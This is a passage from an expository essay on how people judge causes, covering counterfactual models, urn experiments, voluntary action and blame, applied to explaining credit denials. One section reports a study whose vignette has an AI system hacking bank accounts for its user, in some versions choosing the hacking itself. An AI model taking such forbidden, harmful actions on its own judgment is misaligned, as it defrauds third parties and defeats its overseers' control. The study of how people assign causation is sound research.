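Quillien and Lucas therefore borrowed a rule from an earlier model of how people answer "what if" questions. Each time someone imagines an alternative, each basic factor keeps its actual value with probability s, the stability parameter. Otherwise, the factor takes a value at random according to how common each value is. For a factor that was actually present, this gives:

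chance of imagining it as present = s + (1 − s) × P(C)

The value of s ranges from 0, where people ignore what happened, to 1, where they imagine nothing else. Across three of their studies, Quillien and Lucas found that the correlation model fitted best with s = 0.73. At that value, someone thinking about the applicant would imagine her with a short history about 76% of the time, although only 10% of applicants have one.

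With s = 0.73, the correlations under the both-rule become 0.75 for the short history and 0.58 for the high balances. Under the either-rule they become 0.36 and 0.46. The order doesn't change, but the gap under the either-rule shrinks from 0.52 to 0.10. If this value of s is right for loans, people's preference for the high balances under the either-rule should be weak.

### Experiments with urns

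Quillien and Lucas reanalyzed nine earlier studies, including one that asked how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused him to win the presidency. Both models fitted these data well, as did the correlation model with s set to 0, so Quillien and Lucas designed new games in which the two models' predictions differ. In the urn games, participants played ten rounds and then saw the result of another player's round. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the other player won because he drew a colored ball from a particular urn.

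Study 1 used four urns of ten balls each. Two urns held one colored ball each, and the other two held nine each. The player needed colored balls from at least three urns to win, and he drew one from all four urns. No single draw was necessary, because he would have won with any three.

When necessity is 0, K is P(C) times sufficiency. With s = 0, K is 0.08 for an unlikely draw and 0.15 for a likely one, so it predicts that people will favor the likely draws. The correlations are 0.62 and 0.13, so the correlation model predicts that people will favor the unlikely ones. Changing s doesn't reverse either prediction. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average rating of 6.45 and the likely ones 5.35, as the correlation model predicted. The sample was small and the ratings varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant.

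Study 2a tested whether people simply favor the most or least likely cause. A player drew one ball from each of three urns and needed two colored balls to win. Each urn held 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 were colored. In many imagined rounds, he gets a colored ball from the likely urn and none from the unlikely one, so the result depends on the middling urn. Participants did rate the middling urn highest, at 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the unlikely urn and 5.12 for the likely one. This conflicts with K, which predicts the highest rating for the likely urn.

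**Study 2b** used the same urns and rules, but this time the player drew a black ball from the likely urn and won with the other two. The unlikely urn now scored higher than the middling one, 7.65 to 6.36. A model with s = 0 can't explain this reversal because it gives the same scores whatever the player draws. Associations that participants learned while playing can't explain it either, since the practice rounds worked the same way in both studies.

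Study 3, with 545 participants, used one urn of mostly orange balls (95%) and two urns with purple balls (90% and 5%). The player needed at least one ball of each color to win. When he drew colored balls from all three urns, participants rated the orange draw highest, at 7.44, compared with 6.17 and 4.11 for the purple draws. This makes sense if they imagined rounds close to the actual one, because he could have won without one of the purple balls but not without the orange ball. When he drew orange and only the unlikely purple, participants rated the purple draw higher, at 7.57 compared with 6.95 for the orange.

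Study 4 replaced the urns with videos of a game like pinball. A top flipper sends a ball left or right to one of two lower flippers. That lower flipper either directs the ball into a bucket or lets it fall off the screen. The 357 participants rated how much the top flipper's direction caused a win. Their average rating was 7.11 when the lower flipper on the side the ball didn't take pointed away from its bucket, and 4.95 when that flipper pointed toward its bucket.

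The but-for test can explain that difference, because in the second case the player would have won either way. But it can't explain why ratings were slightly higher (6.10 against 5.91) when the other flipper usually pointed away from its bucket rather than toward it, even though the ball never reached that flipper. The correlation model predicted this small effect, and K didn't.

The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with participants' average ratings.

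| | Correlation model, s = 0.73 | K, s = 0.15 | Correlation model, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies 2a and 2b (5 averages) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Study 3 (5 averages) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Study 4 (8 averages) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Correlations over five or eight averages are imprecise, and Quillien and Lucas chose each model's value of s to fit these same studies. K did better on the averages in Study 3, although the two models were almost level on individual ratings. The evidence against s = 0 is much stronger than the evidence against K. Quillien and Lucas also note that they tested only one version of the necessity-sufficiency model, and that other definitions of necessity and sufficiency might do better.

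Quillien and Lucas tested the correlation model with two other rules for staying close to the actual case. In one, people either copy the whole actual situation or imagine a completely new one. In the other, people keep only the alternatives most similar to what happened. The model could not reproduce the ratings with either rule.

### A simpler reading of the urn results

Woodward thinks the results of Studies 2a and 2b can be explained without repeated sampling or a stability parameter. In Study 2a, any of three pairs of draws would win the game. His procedure is to pick the most probable pair, which is the draws from the middling and likely urns, and then the less probable draw in that pair. This selects the draw from the middling urn, which is also the answer participants gave.

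In Study 2b, Woodward sets the black ball aside because it didn't help the player win. That leaves one winning pair, the draws from the unlikely and middling urns, and the draw from the unlikely urn is the less probable of the two. He argues that K and two accounts of what selection is for support this reading. In the first step, the winning combinations are like factors in a disjunction, where the common one does better. In the second, both draws within a combination are needed, so the rare one does better.

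The procedure also works for Study 1, where the most probable winning combinations contain both likely draws and one unlikely draw, and the unlikely draw is the least probable part. But it fails in Study 3. When the player drew all three colored balls, the most probable winning pair was orange with the likely purple. The purple draw, at 90%, was less probable than the orange one, at 95%, so the procedure picks purple, but participants rated the orange draw more than a point higher. Woodward is therefore right that Studies 2a and 2b don't require the stability parameter, but his alternative doesn't account for all the studies.

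### Two blocked balls

An experiment with colliding balls challenges both models. In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) used animations of physical objects to test whether normality matters when there are no people to blame. Balls A and B roll toward a third ball, and each has to get past a blocker that sometimes stops it. In one version, the third ball goes through a gate only if both A and B hit it. In another, one hit is enough. Participants then chose which of two sentences better described what happened, such as that the third ball went through because A got past its blocker or because B did.

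When both balls got through, the choices followed the usual pattern. If the gate needed both hits, participants overwhelmingly chose the ball whose blocker usually stopped it. If one hit was enough, they chose the ball that usually got through.

K and the correlation model both mispredict people's choices when the gate needs both hits and the blockers stop both balls. Either block is enough to keep the third ball out, so this looks like a case where either factor would do. As Woodward explains, K then favors the more common block. The correlation model also favors the more common block, because the correlation between two events is the same as the correlation between their absences. But participants chose each block about half the time, however common it was.

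Neither formula distinguishes between something happening and something failing to happen, but people apparently do. This matters for the either-rule because we can also describe it as granting a loan only to applicants with both low balances and a long history. The case of an applicant who fails both requirements is then like that of the two blocked balls. If she thinks of the denial as something the bank did, the models suggest that she will name her high balances, but if she thinks of it as a loan that didn't come through, the animations suggest that she may have no preference between the two causes.

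### Harder cases

Most of these experiments use a few factors that everyone can see. More recent tests relax those conditions.

In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) studied cases where one event stops another from preventing an outcome. For example, Mike knocks over a bottle in a bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter pushes him, and the bottle spills. The spill depends equally on Mike and Peter, but people usually say that Mike caused it more. On both models, Peter matters only in imagined situations where Jack tries to catch the bottle, so people should rate Peter as more of a cause when Jack's attempt seems normal.

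An experiment with 626 participants found the predicted shift. Participants rated from 0 to 1 how much they agreed that Mike caused the spill and that Peter did. When Jack was slow and the bottle was hard to reach, the average was 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter. When Jack was a skilled juggler who could easily reach the bottle, the averages were 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter. A second experiment, with five other stories and about 2,000 people, also found a shift in the predicted direction overall, but it was much stronger in some stories than in others.

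Both models fitted the ratings, and the correlation model did slightly better. However, O'Neill and colleagues used the causal ratings themselves to estimate how normal each event seemed, which gave the models a lot of freedom to fit. The results are harder to explain if people look only for a physical push from cause to effect, because Jack never touched the bottle.

People often have to explain an outcome without knowing everything that happened. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025) gave 284 participants stories such as one about a cookery contest. Participants could see which dishes a contestant had finished, but had to infer which ones the judges liked. They then picked one fact to explain why the contestant passed or failed.

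Participants chose an unobserved fact 61% of the time, more often than the correlation model predicted. The model fitted their choices better when Droop and colleagues removed the part that selects among causes and replaced it with a rule favoring the most probable contributing facts. Participants still seemed to select among causes, since they favored the rarer of two observed facts. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may cite what they have inferred to save the listener from working it out. If so, the choice of cause depends partly on what the listener already knows, which neither formula includes.

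Another open question is what s corresponds to in the mind. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) proposed that people start from what happened and change it in small steps. Because this takes effort, they stop early, so the alternatives they consider stay close to the actual case. In this model, people who take fewer steps behave as if they had a higher s.

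Rehder and colleagues tested this with 47 students, who each made 56 judgments about hormones in mice. The step-by-step model fitted about as well as the one with s. Both closely matched the average ratings of causes but did less well for individuals. Students' values of s ranged from almost 0 to above 0.75, with a median of 0.26, far below 0.73. A model that leaves out what actually happened best described about a fifth of the students. So 0.73 fits one set of experiments, and we can't assume that it holds for everyone or for every kind of problem.

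Imagining alternatives also gets harder as the number of factors grows. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026) showed people scenes with up to 12 billiard balls. They tested a related model that combines two questions: whether the outcome would have happened without a given ball, and whether that ball affected how the outcome happened. The combination predicted people's causal judgments best, but the second question alone predicted them almost as well. In complex scenes, people's answers to the first question diverged from the model's simulations.

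Lu and colleagues suggest that people may stop simulating alternatives when a scene is too complex and instead track which ball pushed which. A credit model with 60 inputs is more complex than a table with 12 balls, and a loan applicant can't watch the inputs push each other. If she can't simulate the alternatives either, it is unclear how she would choose among the causes.

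## Voluntary human action as the point where explanation stops

Both formulas treat a person's decision as one more factor with a certain frequency, like a spark or a ball drawn from an urn. In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave decisions a special role. They argued that ordinary people pick out causes by two principles. One is abnormality, and the other is that a free, deliberate and informed human act counts as the cause of what follows. People trace an outcome back through physical events until they reach such an act, and they seldom go further.

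Hart and Honoré's example is a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when B, who isn't working with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B's act is the cause, and A's is not. But if a light breeze had revived the flames, people would name A's act as the cause rather than the breeze.

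Hart and Honoré held that a voluntary act can be the cause of an outcome even when the act was natural and probable (Summers 2018, *Commonsense causation in the law*). If someone leaves a bicycle unlocked on a street where thieves take every unlocked bicycle, a thief who takes it still causes the loss.

### What counts as voluntary

"Voluntary" has a narrow meaning here, as small changes to B's story show. If someone forced B to pour the petrol at gunpoint, his act wasn't free. If he thought the can held water, his act wasn't informed. If he was four years old, he didn't understand what petrol does. In each case the explanation continues past B to whoever threatened him, mislabelled the can or left a small child with petrol. Hart and Honoré also counted panic and legal or moral obligation as pressures that can make an act less than voluntary. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton criticised their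 definition as "a remarkable departure from ordinary usage".

In the first edition, they required B to intend the consequence. In the second, in 1985, they called that a mistake and required only that he treat the situation as an opportunity for what he does. If B feeds A's dying fire because he wants the forest to burn, he is the cause under both versions. If he only wants a bigger campfire and the forest burns by accident, the explanation can stop at him only under the later version.

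Hart and Honoré reached these conclusions by reflecting on their own use of words. Critics reasonably objected that this might reveal only how lawyers talk, and psychologists have since tested the principle on other people.

### People, wind and lightning

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, asked participants to rate causes of the forest fire. Summers reports that participants rated a person who fanned the flames as more important than wind that did the same, and a person who started the fire as more important than lightning. The second result is harder to explain by abnormality, since lightning is unusual too.

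Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, used stories about a car, an avalanche and a train to examine whether people prefer voluntary causes just because human acts make a bad outcome more likely than physical causes, such as a breeze, do. According to Summers, people preferred voluntary causes even when both kinds made the outcome equally likely.

Explanations don't stop at just any human action, however. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, found that participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. Participants also gave higher ratings on both measures to acts with foreseeable results. These findings fit "deliberate" and "informed" fairly well. It is less clear whether a person must also intend the final outcome, and Summers describes the studies on that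 point as contradictory.

In the forest fire, B also acts last, and that alone may raise his rating. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) told participants about Alice and Zoe, who both log in to their company's central computer. Neither knows that the computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in. When the two logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said that both caused the email. When Alice logged in first, only 42.5% said both, and 40% named Zoe alone. Zoe knew no more than Alice did, so the principle gives no reason to name her over Alice. The effect of order almost disappeared when the first person had broken a company rule and the second hadn't.

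### When someone else is behind the act

Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested something close to the question of whether an act must be free, in seven experiments with 480 people each, reported in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. Summers still wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet tested that question.

In one of Murray and Lombrozo's six stories, Cedric is having breakfast outdoors in Manhattan. Something falls from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee, and the businessman jumps up and knocks the table into Cedric, who hits his head and dies. In one version, a pigeon has accidentally dropped a nut, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. In another, a tourist drops the nut because he wants Cedric dead and knows the businessman will react this way. In a third, the tourist drops a pill that makes the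 businessman want to kill. Murray and Lombrozo call this third case "bypassing", because the pill bypasses the businessman's normal reasoning and desires.

The table gives the average agreement that each party caused the death, on a scale from 1 to 7, across all six stories. The second person intends to kill in every row.

| What set the second person off | First party caused the death | Second person caused the death |
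|---|---|---|
| An accident involving an animal, object or robot | 3.07 | 6.03 |
| Someone who wanted the death and changed the second person's surroundings | 5.87 | 5.66 |
| Someone who wanted the death and controlled the second person's mind | 6.52 | 4.57 |

(The top row comes from a different experiment from the other two.)

The top row supports Hart and Honoré. When the second party was also an animal or object acting by accident, such as a startled dog in place of the businessman, the first party's average was 4.69. People see the pigeon as less of a cause when a man who means to kill replaces the dog.

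The middle row is a problem for them because the businessman knows what he is doing and intends it, yet people rated the tourist behind him at least as highly. One could object that the threat of scalding coffee makes his act less than free, but that threat is a weak excuse for murder.

Mind control lowered the second person's rating considerably, as expected if it matters whether an action is free. Murray and Lombrozo mostly analyzed an average of four ratings (causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame). The mind-controlled killer's average fell below the midpoint of the scale, but his causation rating stayed above it, so people still tended to call him a cause.

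People also trace harm back through acts that are plainly free. In one experiment in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024), 90 people read a story in which Adam finds Ben online and instructs him to attack Veronica, who dies. They rated Ben's causal responsibility at 89.9 out of 100 and Adam's at 75.0. When Veronica instead survived with a damaged leg and later died in a fall because of it, both men's ratings dropped but stayed high.

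Hart and Honoré could answer that they had a separate account of cases where one person gets another to act, so a hired attacker isn't a clear counterexample. Other findings are harder to answer. Reuter and colleagues describe earlier work on chains in which one event only creates the opportunity for the next. People named the later event if both were physical, but named both events if they were human actions. *Who is to blame when spreading behavior cascades into harm* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 people, who traced harm back through a series of human actions and blamed the person who started it.

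The evidence therefore supports the first half of the principle much better than the second. People look for a voluntary act and rate it highly as a cause, but they often continue back to an earlier voluntary act, especially if the person who performed it wanted the same result.

### Why intended acts stand out

Murray and Lombrozo think intention matters because an intended outcome would still have happened under many other circumstances. They borrow an example from William James, in which Romeo finds a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings blocked from a magnet stay where they are. Philosophers call a causal relation robust when it would still hold if circumstances changed in such ways.

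Robustness can explain the manipulation results. Once the tourist has drugged the coffee, Cedric's death depends much more on the tourist's plan than on what the businessman would normally want. Robustness can also explain why a hired killer reduces the responsibility of the mob boss who hired him, since the killer might disobey. In general, the more steps of the chain a person intended, the higher that person's ratings were and the lower the other person's.

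Murray and Lombrozo inferred robustness from their stories and didn't ask participants about it. More direct evidence comes from Hilton and colleagues' chains, in which each event brings about the next. Murray and Lombrozo report that judgments of how sufficient each cause was for the outcome explained some, but not all, of the preference for voluntary causes in these chains. The preference remained when the probabilities were equal.

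The rival explanation, as with the professor's pen, is that causal judgments follow blame, a view that the psychologist Mark Alicke has developed. Reuter and colleagues found some support for this when they varied whether the two logins deleted important customer emails, deleted dangerous spam or sent the empty email. The outcome affected whom people named as the cause, although neither woman could have foreseen it. The logins were equally robust causes in all three versions, so robustness can't account for the difference.

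Martin and Cushman (2016) found that people gave relatively more punishment to someone who chose to do the right thing and accidentally caused harm than to someone who was forced to do the same thing, although they thought better of the free chooser's character. The difference depended on how they saw her causal role, and they didn't think she had intended more harm. This is hard to explain with a simple blame account, and freedom seems to affect causal judgment even when the person is admirable. Blame may still add to the effect when the person isn't admirable, and Murray and Lombrozo's combined measure can't separate the effect of freedom from that of blame.

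### From the applicant to the reviewing officer

A loan denial can involve a long chain of people. The applicant runs up her card balances, a data supplier reports them, a developer builds the model that scores her application, and an officer at the bank signs the refusal.

On Hart and Honoré's definition, the explanation stops at the officer if she reads the file and is free to overrule the score. If bank policy obliges her to follow the score, her act isn't free, and if she sees only the score, her act is barely informed. In either case, we trace the explanation back through the model to the developer, or to the manager who chose the cutoff. It doesn't stop at the data supplier, who reports everyone's balances and doesn't intend any particular outcome for this loan, or at the applicant, who spent the money freely but didn't know the lender's rule and wasn't trying to get turned down.

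Many lenders have no officer in the chain. The last voluntary act is someone's decision about a rule, and that decision may have been made years before the applicant applied. The person who made it knew the rule would turn down people with files like hers, but had never heard of her. Under the principle, the explanation stops at this decision, but only if people don't treat the model as a place to stop.

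Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Three groups of just over 50 people read different versions and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI caused the losses.

| Who chose what | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
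| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 |

In the top row, the AI that followed orders got a lower rating than the user who gave them, whereas Ben, who followed Adam's orders, got a higher rating than Adam. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because Ben could have refused, while participants may have seen the AI as a tool under its user's control.

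A lending rule that a bank writes by hand resembles the top row, because people chose both the goal and the method. A model trained to predict missed payments is closer to the middle row, because the developer sets the goal and the training process finds the method. If these ratings carried over to lending, people would trace a rejection back to the bank in the first case but only to the model in the second, even if the rule and the model rejected the same applicants. But in the middle row the AI also broke the law while the user made an innocent request. Rule-breaking by itself raises causal ratings, and a credit model working as designed may not break any rule.

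Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause, even when the human and the AI performed the same action. People might therefore see an officer who only repeats the model's verdict as more of a cause than the model. When the story included the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal too, and they gave the user, but not the AI, a lower rating than before.

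The evidence is thin, because these results come from variations on one story about a crime, and a hacking agent is very different from a credit score. The earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review also disagree with each other. People blamed self-driving systems more than humans, judged AI and humans about equally in healthcare, and blamed a farm robot less than a human who made the same decision. When no officer is involved in a denial, the best guess is that people would see the cause as partly the model and partly whoever built it or set its cutoff. The reasons in the applicant's letter are all facts about her and include none of these people's choices.

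## Blame, and naming what the person could have controlled

The cases of the professor's pen and the computer logins both raised the possibility that causal judgments follow blame. Mark Alicke's theory of culpable control is one version of this idea.

### How disapproval affects causal judgments

*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) starts from three kinds of control that a person can have over a harm. She may have chosen her action freely or under pressure. Her action may have contributed a lot or a little to the harm. And she may or may not have wanted and foreseen it. According to most theories of blame, people settle these points before deciding how much blame she deserves.

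Alicke agrees that people consider all three, but he thinks a quicker emotional reaction interferes. People like or dislike the person, her action or the outcome. The reaction may come from relevant evidence, such as her intentions, or from irrelevant facts, such as her looks or race. If it is negative, people tend to review the evidence in a way that favors blaming her, which Alicke calls blame validation. They may overestimate her control, accept weaker evidence than usual, or look for more evidence against her.

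Alicke and a colleague tested the last of these with a story about a subway passenger. Four teenagers ask him for money, he feels threatened, and he shoots one of them dead. There were four witnesses, two on each side, and participants could read testimony from three of them. Of the participants who had learned that the teenagers were star athletes collecting for their team, 75% chose to read more from the prosecution's side, compared with 40% of those who had learned that the teenagers were gang members.

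The best-known evidence about causes comes from an earlier study, *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992). Alicke gave 174 students a story about John, who hits another car at an intersection while driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. He is hurrying home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine from them, depending on the version. Something else also contributes to the crash. The students had to complete the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was..." with a single cause.

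| What else contributed | Named John (present) | Named John (cocaine) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| A branch hiding the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| The other driver running a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| All versions | 43 of 87 | 69 of 87 |

John drives equally fast in both versions, but 79% of students named him as the cause when he was hiding cocaine, compared with 49% when he was hiding a present. Their average ratings of how far he was a cause, on a scale from 0 to 10, were much closer, at 6.50 and 5.70. Many students may have seen two nearly equal causes, so that disliking John was enough to decide which one they named.

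A loan officer could make a similar choice under the mixed rule, which treats a payment missed because of a hospital bill the same as one missed because of gambling. But if the officer knew about the gambling, she might be more willing to name the missed payment as the reason for the denial.

In another of Alicke's studies, 290 students read about Robert, who misses a concert after four delays of equal length. One delay was his fault, such as a stop for speeding, and the other three mostly weren't. Alicke concluded that people saw the most blameworthy delay as the strongest cause. However, he had asked students for three ways events could have gone differently so that Robert made the concert. The fact people imagine changing may not be the one they would call the cause, as in the story of the drunk driver and the unusual route.

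### Three other explanations

The philosopher Justin Sytsma thinks people who give the rule-breaker a higher rating are using the word "cause" correctly. On his view, the ordinary concept includes a claim about responsibility, so "John caused the accident" means something close to "John is responsible for the accident". If so, causal ratings should depend on facts that bear on responsibility but not on irrelevant ones, such as a person's general character.

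The case of the speeding driver seems to count against this, but Sytsma found that people also think the driver with the cocaine is worse at driving, which is relevant to a crash. Further experiments in *The Character of Causation* (Sytsma 2019) found that bad character affected causal ratings only when people inferred something relevant from it, such as that the person knew what would happen or wanted it to happen.

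The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that "cause" has two senses, one purely factual and the other about who should answer for the outcome. When someone has broken a rule, people tend to hear "Who caused the problem?" as a question about accountability. If so, the professor's high rating reflects how participants understood the question and may not be evidence of how they think causes work.

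In *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, Kominsky and Phillips (2019) defend the remaining account, the counterfactual one behind the two formulas. On this account, a broken rule makes people imagine the rule-breaker complying. People needn't disapprove of anyone for this to happen, and rare events should affect them in the same way.

### Faulty levers, ignorant gardeners and good outcomes

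Samland and Waldmann supported their account with a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni. Their employer wants both to use the same fertilizer, because mixing two kinds could damage the plants. Benni uses a different kind, and the plants that both men tend dry up. Samland and Waldmann found that breaking the instruction affected whether people named Benni as the cause, but not whether they named his fertilizer. Whether Benni knew about the instruction also mattered. Both results make sense if the question is about accountability, since people don't hold fertilizer accountable and Benni has an excuse if he didn't know.

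In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) repeated the experiment with 610 people, but first asked them whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. The answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments. So ignorance doesn't help decide between the accounts, because it excuses Benni but also makes alternatives to his action seem less relevant.

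Phillips and Kominsky's second experiment provides a better test. A professor pulls the red lever of a vending machine and an assistant pulls the black one, and a student who later needs a pencil finds none left. In one version, professors aren't allowed to take pencils. In another, both people follow the rules, but the red lever is faulty and drops a broken pencil along with the eraser the professor wanted. The 258 participants who passed the comprehension checks tended to name the professor over the assistant in the first version, but not the red lever over the black one. In the second version, they favored the red lever but not the professor.

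The red lever malfunctioned often, so people weren't just picking something rare. It is also hard to see how they could have taken a question about a lever to be about accountability. *Crossed Wires* (Sytsma 2021) challenges this objection by investigating whether people really reserve blame and responsibility for agents. If they are willing to blame a lever, Sytsma's account can explain the result, but then it is hard to think of an object that could provide evidence against it.

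In a third experiment, Phillips and Kominsky removed the rule-breaking and the malfunction and asked people to think of alternatives to what the professor or the lever did. Thinking of alternatives changed causal judgments in the same way as a broken rule or a fault. Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, concedes that a similar, earlier finding looks like compelling evidence for the counterfactual account, though he favors another explanation.

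Blame also has difficulty explaining people's ratings in games with coin flips and balls drawn from boxes, where rarity affects the ratings although nobody has done anything wrong. But that doesn't show that rarity and rule-breaking work in the same way when people judge each other. *Following the FAD* argues that two theories of causation would match ordinary judgments better if they left out what is typical and included only rules about what people should do. Sytsma (2019), in *Structure and Norms*, reports that when the stories vary more widely, the pattern of ratings fits the rival accounts better than the counterfactual one. People may judge chance events and conduct by different processes.

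Sytsma's account also makes a correct prediction about the trolley problem, in which someone can flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. Sytsma and Livengood (2022), in *Causal attributions and the trolley problem*, note that people think she ought to flip the switch but hold her more responsible for the outcome if she does. They found that people are also more inclined to say she caused the outcome if she flips it. The counterfactual account predicts the opposite. The comparison is confounded, though, because flipping the switch is an action and leaving it alone isn't.

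The doctor who broke hospital policy got a higher causal rating than the pharmacist even though the patient recovered. Blame could still explain this, because in Alicke's theory people can disapprove of an action whatever its result, so they may have wanted to find fault with the doctor. Reuter and colleagues varied both the rule and the outcome in the story of Alice and Zoe's computer logins. Whether Zoe broke a rule had a large effect on whom people named, and this effect depended at most slightly on whether the logins did harm, did good or did nothing.

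*Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which participants rated people who knew something relevant to an outcome as more of a cause of it than people who did the same thing in ignorance, even when nobody had bad intentions or did anything immoral. Participants thought of more ways the knowledgeable person could have prevented the outcome, and this accounted for the difference in ratings.

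### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

Zoe broke a rule meant to keep someone free to answer the phone. The rule had nothing to do with the emails, but if she had obeyed it, she would not have logged in and the computer would not have done anything. The counterfactual account can therefore explain why people named her. It works less well for rules that, if obeyed, would not have changed the outcome.

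Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, tested such rules in five preregistered experiments with 2,688 people. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches colored powder over the crowd. Nobody there knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are hurt. In different versions, the festival has no relevant rule, forbids smoking, forbids going topless (Mark is in his underwear), or has asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record. In the cap version, Mark agreed to wear one but didn't.

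In another story, sparks from a construction site set fire to trash bags that Mark left outside his building. He may have broken a rule against leaving things near the entrance, one requiring blue bags, or one requiring a special sailor's knot.

The table shows how much each broken rule raised Mark's rating as a cause, compared with the version without a rule. The differences are measured in standard deviations, so 1 is a large effect. Some participants read only one version, and others read the version without a rule and one with a rule on the same page.

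| Rule Mark broke | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, one version | Trash bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but unrelated | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

(The two formats calculate the standard deviation differently, so the pattern matters more than the exact sizes.)

People who read one version thought Mark was more of a cause of the injuries when he wasn't wearing a green cap. This is hard to reconcile with the counterfactual account, because the powder would have caught fire with or without the cap. A defender could answer that when someone breaks a rule, people think about everything he might have done differently, including not smoking. Sytsma's account also has trouble explaining the result, because the cap is irrelevant to Mark's responsibility for a fire.

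Güver and Kneer tested whether participants had inferred something relevant from the broken rule, such as that Mark knew about the danger or wanted people to get hurt. The silly and unrelated rules had no significant effect on either inference. Looking back, participants did think the accident had been more foreseeable when Mark had broken a rule, but this couldn't explain the causal ratings once Güver and Kneer corrected for hindsight.

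When participants saw the two versions side by side, more than 70% gave Mark the same causal rating whether or not he had broken a silly or unrelated rule. Güver and Kneer conclude that people themselves don't think such rules should count, and that the effect is a bias. This is reasonable, but the format may also have prompted people to be consistent. Everyone in those groups read the version without a rule first, which made the difference easy to spot.

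The effect on causal ratings also disappeared when Güver and Kneer statistically controlled for how much people blamed Mark. This fits Alicke's theory, but it can't establish that the blame came first, since people may blame Mark more because they see him as more of a cause.

The experiments are strong evidence that irrelevant disapproval can raise a person's causal rating, but they don't settle why relevant rules matter. The effect of those rules was smaller in the side-by-side format but still substantial, and most participants rated Mark differently in the two versions. Every account can explain that. Samland and Waldmann's can also explain the effect of the silly rules, if people who disapprove of Mark take the question to be whether he should be held accountable for the injuries.

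### The case for reasons the applicant can change

People also single out a person's conduct for reasons other than disapproval. Alicke describes three standards for choosing a cause, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg compared to a lantern, a handle and a stain. By the lantern standard, we choose the factor that shows what was different this time. By the handle standard, we choose the factor we can use to get a different result, and by the stain standard, the one that marks the person at fault.

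For the loan applicant, the handle is the most useful of the three. Under the both-rule, the handle is her balances, even though people would probably name her short history as the cause. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) use the term "recourse" for a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs they can act on, such as income, rather than inputs such as age. An applicant without recourse will keep getting the same answer as long as the lender uses the model.

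Naming something she can change helps only if changing it would be enough. Under the either-rule, a letter that mentioned only her balances would give the cause most people would probably pick, but it would be bad advice while her history is short.

Byrne's envelope experiment showed that ordinary explanations don't always favor what a person can control, either. An applicant whose rejection letter lists only things she can change may learn what to do next but not why the bank turned her down.

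### The assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) criticizes both advice of this kind and the reasons that United States credit law requires lenders to give. Both name a few features of a decision and omit the rest. The paper argues that such explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

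One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Raise your income" is a goal rather than an action. The applicant could ask for a raise, take a second job or change employers, but changing employers would shorten her length of employment, which is another common reason for denial.

Software that looks for the easiest change also has to compare different kinds of changes, such as $5,000 less card debt and two more years of credit history. It can do this by measuring how much each feature varies in the training data. But that variation doesn't show how hard a change would be for a particular person. Someone with savings could pay off the debt in a day, while someone without savings might need years.

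The advice may also ignore the rest of the applicant's life. If she empties her savings to clear her cards, she may get the car loan and then fall behind on the rent. The advice assumes that the model will stay the same until she reapplies, that moving a feature further in the recommended direction never hurts, and that the only possible outcomes are approval and rejection. But lenders update their models, and an applicant who barely qualifies may get a loan at a high interest rate.

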